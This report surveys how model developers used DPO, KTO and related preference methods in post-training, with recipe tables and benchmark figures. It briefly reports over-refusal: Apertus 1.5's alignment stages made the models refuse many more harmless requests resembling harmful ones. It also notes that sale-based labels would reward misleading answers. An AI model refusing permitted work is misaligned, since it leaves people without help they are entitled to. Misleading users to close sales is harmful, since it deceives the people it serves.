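| Jan 2026 | Ministral 3 Instruct, Mistral | Online | A pairwise reward model | SFT, DPO |
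| Jan 2026 | Ministral 3 Reasoning, Mistral | Online | A pairwise reward model | SFT, RL, DPO |
| Oct 2026 | Apertus 1.5 8B, Swiss universities | Online | A Qwen model | SFT, RL, DPO, self-distillation |
| Oct 2026 | Apertus 1.5 70B, Swiss universities | Offline, then online | Two Qwen models | SFT, RL, DPO |
| Nov 2026 | Limite 1B, Paradigma | Offline, length-normalised | No judge | Distillation, DPO, then RL alternating with SFT |

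Developers have changed where DPO comes in training. In 2023 it was the last stage and the only preference training. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were trained with DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ministral 3 Reasoning and Apertus 1.5 reversed that order, using reinforcement learning for mathematics, code and following precise instructions, then DPO to improve general conversation.

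Other large developers also used DPO in 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek applied it to its first general language model in January 2024 but had switched to GRPO by the time it released V3 that December. Alibaba used DPO followed by GRPO for Qwen2.5, Microsoft used two rounds of DPO for Phi-4, and Meta used a light DPO stage after online reinforcement learning for Llama 4. A more recent example is LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of open models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO directly after supervised fine-tuning, with a separate public dataset for each of two model sizes.

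### Llama 3: DPO with a reward model

Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, is the biggest model in the table. Meta trained it in six rounds, and Lambert and Timbers summarise each round in five steps:

1. Train a reward model.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt.
3. Use the reward model to keep the best ones.
4. Fine-tune the language model on those responses.
5. Run DPO.

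The best models from one round then supplied responses for the next.

Llama 3 had no online reinforcement learning, but it still needed a reward model. DPO replaced only the step in which PPO would have optimised the policy against that model's scores. Meta also avoided the main weakness of a single offline run, because each round used responses from a recent version of Llama 3. This resembles the semi-online DPO that Lanchantin and colleagues later tested, although Meta updated the responses far less often.

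Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, even though it is one of the best-funded developers in the field and could have used another method. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta explained that it had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing for large models and did better, especially on instruction-following tests.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On the Interconnects podcast, Lambert recalls that the recipe has only three stages largely because the institute wanted to beat Meta's results with a much smaller organisation. The institute used the same recipe for OLMo 2 a month later.

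OLMo 3 extended the recipe to reasoning. Its separate "Think" and "Instruct" branches each go through all three stages. In the Think branch, the responses compared in DPO include the reasoning before the answer. Lambert says the team added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding the recipe around large-scale reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek had done with R1 in January 2025. He considers adding reasoning to an existing recipe easier, but thinks it limits how far a developer can keep improving the model.

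Blank and colleagues give the make-up of the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model:

- 125,000 delta-learning pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B.
- 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the responses of 23 open models.
- 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns.

The institute published this data, and other developers have reused it. Apertus 1.5 takes its preference prompts from the Instruct dataset, and Limite 1B takes whole pairs from the Think dataset. Developers reused UltraFeedback in a similar way in 2023, so small teams may still use DPO as much because the data is free as because the method is simple.

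### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a fully open family of models from a project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO stage of training in more detail than most developers give, including the settings that failed.

The prompts came from the OLMo 3 Instruct dataset, without its responses and labels. For the offline data, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt, and Qwen3 235B rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The highest-rated answer became the chosen response and the lowest-rated one the rejected response, which produced 245,898 pairs. The ratings within a pair differed by an average of 3.8 points out of a possible 4.

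Pairs this far apart mostly match a strong model's response with a weak model's. Qwen models wrote 76% of the chosen responses, and three small models wrote 73% of the rejected ones. The judge wrote 22% of the chosen responses, and Xu, Turki and colleagues accept that it may have favoured its own responses. Blank and colleagues' findings on OLMo 3 suggest that the policy may also learn traits of the Qwen models that are unrelated to quality.

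For online DPO, the model being trained generated responses to each prompt, 12 for the 8B model and 8 for the 70B. A smaller judge, Qwen3.6 27B, rated them for helpfulness only, and training used the highest- and lowest-rated responses. The smaller judge matched or beat the larger one on three tests of judging, and the four ratings had been so closely correlated that one could replace all four.

The table shows scores immediately before and after the whole DPO stage. The researchers used the development tests to guide their choices and set six other tests aside.

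| Measure | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 development tests | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out tests | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 43.0 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
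| Degenerate outputs | 1.7% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 3.3% |

On the development tests, DPO added 5.5 points at 8B and 5.9 at 70B, while the reinforcement learning before it had added 2.0 and 3.1. On the six held-out tests, DPO added 2.4 points at 8B but only 0.7 at 70B, where reinforcement learning had added 2.5. The held-out sample is small and doesn't include chat, where DPO helped most, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about the development figures. The alignment stages also made both models refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

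### Why the 70B model needed offline DPO first

The researchers compared four ways of applying DPO to an intermediate version of the 8B model. The average development score rose from 51.4 to 54.0 with offline DPO, 54.6 with online DPO, 55.4 with offline followed by online DPO, and 55.5 with both kinds of data mixed in every step. On the final versions of the model, online DPO alone matched the mixture, so they chose it because it was simpler.

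At 70B, online DPO alone left the model with short, brittle responses. Reinforcement learning had already cut the average chat response from 367 to 253 tokens, and offline DPO raised it to 495. In a separate comparison that started each method from the same model, responses averaged 501 tokens after offline DPO and 231 after online DPO. The final recipe therefore used offline DPO to restore the length, then online DPO.

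In that comparison, offline DPO had a slightly higher overall average than online DPO (56.1 against 55.5), helped by a large lead on chat (39.5 against 24.2). Online DPO did better on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Language-model judges often rate longer answers higher, so longer responses may account for part of the 70B model's gain on chat.

The best online settings for the 8B model also worked poorly on an earlier 70B model. When the researchers used them there, responses shrank from 280 to 160 tokens and the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate and a larger β prevented both drops. A developer who tried only the first settings might have concluded that online DPO doesn't work on large models.

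### Length-normalised DPO

Tülu 3, LFM2, Apertus 1.5 and Limite 1B all use a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |y|. The implicit reward becomes

(β / |y|) · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Suppose training makes every token in two responses 1% more probable. The log-ratio is then about 1 for a 100-token response and 10 for a 1,000-token response. Standard DPO gives the longer response ten times the implicit reward, while the length-normalised version gives both the same reward.

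Length normalisation also explains why Apertus's developers used a β of 25 for offline DPO, when a typical value is 0.1. For a 500-token response, dividing β by the length gives 25 / 500 = 0.05, the value that worked best when they tried standard DPO.

They compared standard DPO with length-normalised DPO by training many models from the supervised version of Apertus 1.0 8B. The best of 60 standard runs raised the average score by 4.1 points, and the best length-normalised run raised it by 5.5. But standard DPO did better on chat, scoring 37.7 on AlpacaEval against 30.2 for the length-normalised version.

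Length matters even more for written-out reasoning, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. The company Paradigma built Limite 1B, a small model only for mathematics. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (*Limite 1B*, 2026) first trained it to imitate a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions, then ran length-normalised DPO on delta-learning pairs with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens. The DPO stage took only 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. Three runs of reinforcement learning followed, with short supervised stages in between. The finished model scored 94% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, but that score reflects the whole training process and can't be credited to DPO.

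### Recipes without DPO

The next table lists recipes from 2026 with no DPO stage. All except the last are based on the outlines by Lambert and Timbers. An outline can leave out a minor stage, so the table is more reliable as evidence of the main methods in these recipes than as evidence that no developer used DPO.

| Date | Model and developer | Stages in order |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot | SFT on text, then RL on text and images together |
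| Jan 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi | SFT, about six specialist models, on-policy distillation into one |
| Feb 2026 | GLM-5, Z.ai | SFT, then RL for reasoning, for agents and for general use, with distillation between stages |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4, DeepSeek | More than ten specialist models, on-policy distillation into one |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA | SFT, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |
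| June 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft | Three specialist RL runs, SFT on their outputs, a final RL run |
| Sept 2026 | Rufus-Air, Amazon | SFT, six RL stages for particular skills, then RL against a reward model |

In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say they chose online reinforcement learning over DPO for their preference stage so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset. They used GRPO with an existing open reward model.

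Chang and colleagues kept 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and ignored the labels. The dataset already has a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt. They could have trained a model with DPO directly on those pairs, but the chosen responses averaged only 79 tokens and came from much older models.

This final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult requests from 83% to 89% and on creative writing from 39% to 53%. A few other tests the researchers monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. The method worked, but they didn't report a DPO run for comparison. Their argument applies only to offline DPO, since online DPO also trains on the policy's own responses.

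### On-policy distillation

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation combines several specialist models into one. A developer first trains a separate teacher for each area, such as mathematics, coding or web search, usually by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The final model, called the student, then writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher for that area calculates the probability it would have given each token. Training minimises the average of log(student's probability / teacher's probability) over the tokens that the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 10%, the log-ratio is 1.4 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the log-ratio is −0.7 and training makes it more likely.

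This average is the same KL divergence as in the RLHF objective, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Unlike DPO, the method needs no comparisons, and the student gets feedback on every token instead of one label per pair of responses. It also fits easily into existing reinforcement learning systems, which already have the student generate responses.

Lambert and Timbers attribute the spread of distillation to a problem with reinforcement learning. When developers mix mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run, improving one area eventually makes another worse. With distillation, separate teams can train separate teachers at the same time. Distillation therefore mainly replaces one large reinforcement learning run, and its success doesn't show that DPO was failing.

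On Interconnects, Lambert reads out NVIDIA's finding that teachers with very different training couldn't be merged well in one straightforward step. NVIDIA suspected that such teachers give unreliable feedback because the student's responses are unlike their training data. Timbers also points out that the merged model was usually still noticeably worse than its teachers in their own areas.

The last stage of training Apertus 1.5 8B uses a related method without a separate teacher. A judge reads a response alongside the project's published charter of values and writes advice on improving the response. The model then recalculates the probability of each token with that advice in its prompt, and training moves the probabilities it gives without the advice towards these new ones. This stage raised the score for following the charter from 56.8 to 66.7, but lowered the MATH score from 44.6 to 41.4.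 The developers left it out of the 70B model because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they discovered that the cause was a mismatch in how two runs split text into tokens.

### Why did DPO decline?

Timbers says DPO disappeared from the leading recipes after DeepSeek R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of training. He and Lambert offer three hypotheses to explain this in the podcast and in Lambert's lecture.

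OLMo 3 learned from the outputs of several stronger models, mostly Qwen and DeepSeek, whose style differs greatly from its own. Lambert thinks this leaves rough edges that DPO is good at removing. DPO should help less when a developer generates more of its training data with its own models, because there are fewer rough edges to remove.

The published results only partly support Lambert's explanation. Apertus 1.5 fits it, since the model had learned from other models' outputs and gained a lot from DPO. But Ministral 3 Instruct learned mainly from one teacher, Mistral Medium 3, and still improved significantly with online DPO. In both cases DPO also added a new source of feedback, a judge or reward model, so the gains may have come from that feedback rather than from tidying up earlier training. A proper test would run the same DPO stage on two versions of a model, one trained on its own outputs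 and one on outputs from many other models.

Lambert sees DPO as "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model", and thinks most leading developers have the engineers to do something better. This broadly fits the two tables, where most of the developers using DPO since 2025 are small companies, universities and non-profits, or have used it on small models.

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 even though it had plenty of engineers, and DPO is not always simple to run. Online DPO for Apertus 1.5 70B used 144 machines, 16 of them just for judging. By contrast, Amazon's team ran its reinforcement learning stages on 8 to 32 machines, using a recipe built on open-source software. Reinforcement learning has become easier to set up, which weakens one of the original reasons for using DPO.

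Capacity is also a better explanation for moving from offline to online training than for abandoning DPO's loss, since online DPO needs most of the same infrastructure as GRPO and gave similar results in tests by Lanchantin and colleagues.

Timbers suspects some of these changes follow fashion more than careful experiments. His example is Nemotron 3 Super, another NVIDIA model, which made large gains from a traditional RLHF stage after that approach had also gone out of fashion. Lambert similarly expects DPO would work with automatically checked answers, but thinks the idea is "intellectually less appealing" to researchers.

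The Rufus-Air report, which includes no DPO run, is consistent with this. But developers can have good reasons for a choice they haven't tested themselves, and by 2025 several published studies had found online training better than offline DPO. Fashion is therefore most plausible as an explanation for why so few developers tried online DPO.

Convenience may matter more than any of the three. A developer that already runs reinforcement learning on mathematics and code can add a reward model to the same system and train on preferences there. Timbers describes leading developers doing roughly this, with preferences now part of the reward. A separate DPO stage would need its own data and tuning, so it would be worth keeping only if it clearly improved the model.

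### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published only parts of how they train their main models. OpenAI described using PPO for InstructGPT in 2022, and mentioned several reward signals in its 2025 account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Anthropic described reinforcement learning from AI feedback in its 2022 paper on constitutional AI. Google described distillation and reinforcement learning in its 2025 report on the open Gemma 3 models, but these are separate from its main Gemini models.

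These accounts show that all three companies have used reinforcement learning, but not whether the current ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini models also had a DPO stage. Lambert and Timbers say that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but they don't name companies or rule out DPO within those stages.

### DPO as a service for customers

Some companies also sell DPO as a way for customers to adapt a finished model. In a February 2026 guide to its Foundry platform, Microsoft (2026) explains how to upload pairs of preferred and non-preferred responses and start a DPO job with a few lines of code. It recommends DPO for tone, brand voice, safety and general helpfulness, and reinforcement learning with a grader for complex reasoning. According to the guide, DPO needs more computing power than supervised fine-tuning but less than reinforcement learning.

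OpenAI has also offered DPO fine-tuning as a service. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), a paper on how training affects a model's ability to adopt different perspectives, used it to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini. Each run made three passes over only 438 preference pairs, built from 219 questions with the answer options in both orders. The service let the researchers set β, and they tried values from 0.05 to 2.

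Offline DPO suits a fine-tuning service because the customer only has to supply a fixed file of comparisons. Such a service shows that customers want DPO, but not how the provider trained the original model. Microsoft, for example, offered DPO on Foundry in the same year that it released MAI-Thinking-1, whose published training outline has no DPO stage.

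## Who uses KTO?

KTO has few documented users. A search found no leading laboratory that has trained a flagship model with it. The clearest commercial example is a 7-billion-parameter model from the German company Aleph Alpha, though the company's documents are inconsistent about whether it used KTO or DPO. KTO appears more often in research papers. NVIDIA and Hugging Face have released models trained with closely related methods.

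The search covered technical reports naming KTO that were posted on arXiv since June 2025, and documents about Contextual AI, Aleph Alpha, OLMoE and Nemotron 3. It didn't cover every laboratory's reports and model cards, so finding no leading user is weak evidence that none exists.

| Kind of evidence | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Flagship model from a leading laboratory | None |
| Smaller or specialised released model | Aleph Alpha's Pharia 7B (documents conflict), Contextual AI's version of Mistral 7B |
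| Training software | Contextual AI's own code, Hugging Face's TRL library |
| Research | Contextual AI's Archangel models, a trial version of OLMoE, papers on mathematics, code, tool use, factual accuracy and healthcare |

### Contextual AI

Contextual AI announced KTO in December 2023. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, Ethayarajh presents it as a way for companies to train models on their own customer data. The company released 56 research models at the same time, under the name Archangel. They cover seven sizes, from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and eight training methods, so only seven used KTO and the rest are for comparison.

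Contextual AI's *Contextual KTO Mistral PairRM* (2024) is the model card for a version of Mistral 7B Instruct trained with three rounds of KTO. The model from each round served as the reference model for the next. In March 2024, the final model ranked second among the verified entries on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard. Its training data was a public dataset that the company Snorkel had built for DPO.

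KTO came closest to a larger release with OLMoE, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues tried both DPO and KTO, and made the DPO version the official Instruct model (*OLMoE*, 2024). Training with DPO on 60,800 pairs from UltraFeedback raised the model's average score on seven tests from 54.0 to 57.7. Niklas Muennighoff and Douwe Kiela co-wrote both the OLMoE and KTO papers, so unfamiliarity with KTO doesn't explain the team's choice.

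Contextual AI's main product is its Grounded Language Model, which answers questions from a company's documents. The launch announcement doesn't name an alignment method. In a Google Cloud customer profile, which doesn't mention KTO, a Contextual AI researcher says the company drew on its experience with other models, including reward models, for the product's reinforcement learning. Customers can tune their own systems on the company's platform. In *Announcing the General Availability of the Contextual AI Platform*, Kiela says they do this with sample queries, model answers and supporting evidence. Such data is closer to what supervised fine-tuning uses than to the customer reactions that KTO was meant to use.

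There is no public evidence that KTO became the company's standard method, though the company may have used it at some stage of the product's training.

### Aleph Alpha's Pharia

Aleph Alpha released two versions of Pharia-1-LLM-7B in August 2024. The "control" version had only supervised fine-tuning, and the "control-aligned" version had a further stage for helpfulness and safety. Aleph Alpha's *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM* says this stage used KTO with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, but the model card, *Pharia 1 LLM 7B control*, says it used DPO.

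The announcement is probably right, because it gives the settings and mentions KTO again when discussing side effects, while the model card has only one sentence on the method. The training data also suits KTO. Early in training, the model began to repeat parts of its responses, so the developers collected these responses and added them as undesirable examples. With KTO, they could do this without finding a better response to each prompt. They also added safe responses as desirable examples and unsafe ones from the control version as undesirable.

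The model card compares the two versions, which gives an unusually detailed view of what the stage did to a commercial model.

| Measure | Control | Control-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses to prompts that invite them | 35.0% | 8.9% |
| Deceitful responses to the same prompts | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Average deviation from a requested length | 70% | 139% |
| Concise responses to engineering prompts | 91.9% | 81.8% |
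| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4% | 52.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in English | 29.2% | 37.8% |
| The same test in German | 41.2% | 40.3% |

The alignment stage made the model much safer but worse at controlling length. When asked for 100 words, the aligned version missed by an average of 139. Aleph Alpha also found its answers more generic, and recommended the unaligned version for summarising and extracting information. The company blames synthetic training data and the tendency of language-model judges to favour long answers. That is plausible, since KTO left the average length about the same in tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues. But the stage changed both the data and the loss, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

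Pharia also wasn't trained on the kind of data that motivated KTO. The announcement says the preferences came from people and language models, and Aleph Alpha states that it does not log what users type or train on user data.

### Software and research papers

Contextual AI publishes training code for KTO, and Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, includes an implementation that Jung and colleagues used in their experiments. Developers can therefore test KTO easily without writing it themselves, but the availability of code is only weak evidence of how many developers use it.

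Researchers have applied KTO to mathematics, code and diffusion models, as described earlier. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compares it with DPO and PPO on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Some of these papers use KTO for its loss, even though they also had the data for DPO. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) trains models to use external tools and writes KTO's loss for a pair of good and bad answers. It argues that KTO can avoid a failure of DPO because weighting the two answers separately keeps the gradients more stable.

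*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses KTO with doctors' replies rewritten to be more soothing as the desirable examples and the original replies as the undesirable ones. An original reply may be good medical advice that is just less comforting than the rewrite. DPO would teach the model to prefer the soothing version, whereas KTO also treats the original as undesirable in itself.

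### Binary classifier optimisation in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is an open model with 30 billion parameters that takes text, images, video and audio. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a preference stage, after supervised fine-tuning, that adds the DPO loss to the loss from binary classifier optimisation (BCO), the log-loss method that Jung and colleagues proposed as an alternative to KTO. For this stage, NVIDIA generated several responses to each visual task and labelled each response by whether its answer was correct. Four stages of reinforcement learning followed.

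BCO takes the same labels as KTO but gives more weight to correct answers that the model is unlikely to produce. If an answer's scaled log-ratio is 3 below the reference point, KTO gives it 18% of KTO's maximum weight, while BCO gives it 95% of BCO's maximum. BCO therefore seems better suited to answers checked by a program, because their labels are less likely to be wrong. Training with the two losses also ends at different points when people disagree about a response, but this matters less here because each answer is either right or wrong.

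Adding BCO to DPO makes the loss depend partly on the level of each reward, as well as on the gap between them. DPO's loss is 0.13 whether the chosen and rejected responses have implicit rewards of 1 and −1 or of −1 and −3, even though the chosen response has lost probability in the second case. With its shift at zero, BCO's loss is 0.63 in the first case and 1.36 in the second, so it discourages the drop. This protection is only partial because the shift follows the average reward. If both rewards in every pair fall by 2, the shift also falls by 2 and BCO's loss returns to 0.63.

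NVIDIA took this combination from *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), which calls it mixed preference optimisation and includes a third, supervised loss on the good responses. On a test of step-by-step reasoning about images, a model scored 68.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.4% after BCO alone and 79.1% after the full mixture. Training on binary labels alone therefore produced 9.9 of the full mixture's 10.6-point gain on that test. NVIDIA's main benchmark results are for the finished model, so they don't show how much this stage contributed to Nemotron.

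### Anchored preference optimisation in SmolLM3

Hugging Face reportedly trained SmolLM3, its small open model of July 2025, with anchored preference optimisation (APO). D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues at Ghent University, Stanford and Contextual AI introduced the method in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Winnie Xu and Douwe Kiela, who both worked on APO, also co-wrote the KTO paper.

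APO trains on pairs, as DPO does. One version, APO-Zero, differs from KTO mainly in fixing the reference point at zero. Suppose β is 0.1, the estimated drift is 20, and a desirable response also has a log-ratio of 20. KTO gives the response full weight because its log-ratio equals the estimated drift, which is KTO's reference point. APO-Zero gives it only 42% of that weight because its log-ratio is well above zero. As training moves the policy away from the reference model, APO-Zero therefore reduces the weight on typical desirable responses sooner than KTO does.

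KTO was meant to make paired responses unnecessary, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues work on building better pairs. They find that models learn more from comparisons when the two responses contrast clearly. In a post about this research, Contextual AI calls conventional alignment methods "underspecified" and reports roughly twice the improvement with its new methods.

### Why are there so few deployments?

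The best-supported explanation for why developers chose DPO is that public data comes in pairs, though this is still an inference. Contextual AI trained both Archangel and its Mistral model on comparisons, and OLMoE used pairs from UltraFeedback. Even Jung and colleagues, who wanted to study realistic thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, had to simulate it from UltraFeedback's AI ratings. They counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A developer who already has pairs can split them for KTO, but this saves nothing on labels.

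KTO also arrived just as preference pairs were becoming cheap. In December 2023, Ethayarajh called data the "remaining bottleneck" because there were only a handful of public preference datasets and asking people for more was expensive. UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, had come out two months earlier, and an AI comparison now costs about a cent. Cheaper pairs may have made KTO less appealing. That is conjecture, although the fall in price is well documented and most developers in the published DPO recipes used AI labels.

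KTO's results gave developers little reason to switch. It roughly matches DPO in most tests. In one experiment on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Jung and colleagues found that KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO did. They used the same settings throughout, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. But for a team with a working DPO setup, matching DPO's results would hardly justify tuning a new method.

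Tasks with checkable answers ought to suit KTO, as in the work on code by Nechnech and colleagues. But developers mostly use such tasks for reinforcement learning, where a program can mark new responses throughout training. Lambert recalls that work on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025, so KTO had about a year before attention moved to reinforcement learning. That shift is documented, but the idea that it displaced KTO is conjecture. Experiments have found that fresh responses work better than stored ones, but they tested DPO and IPO, so they support the conjecture only by analogy.

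Companies with millions of user ratings may also be using KTO without saying so, but nothing public confirms this. Meta and OpenAI have both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but neither is known to have used KTO with them.

Such data may also be less useful than it appears. Ethayarajh suggests that a company could label a response desirable if it led to a sale and undesirable if it didn't. If 3% of conversations end in a sale, then with KTO's recommended weights, each sale would count 32 to 49 times as much as each failure. At the lower weight, any response that leads to a sale more than 3% of the time counts as good. But a good answer to someone who never meant to buy still gets an undesirable label, and a misleading answer that closes a sale gets a desirable one.
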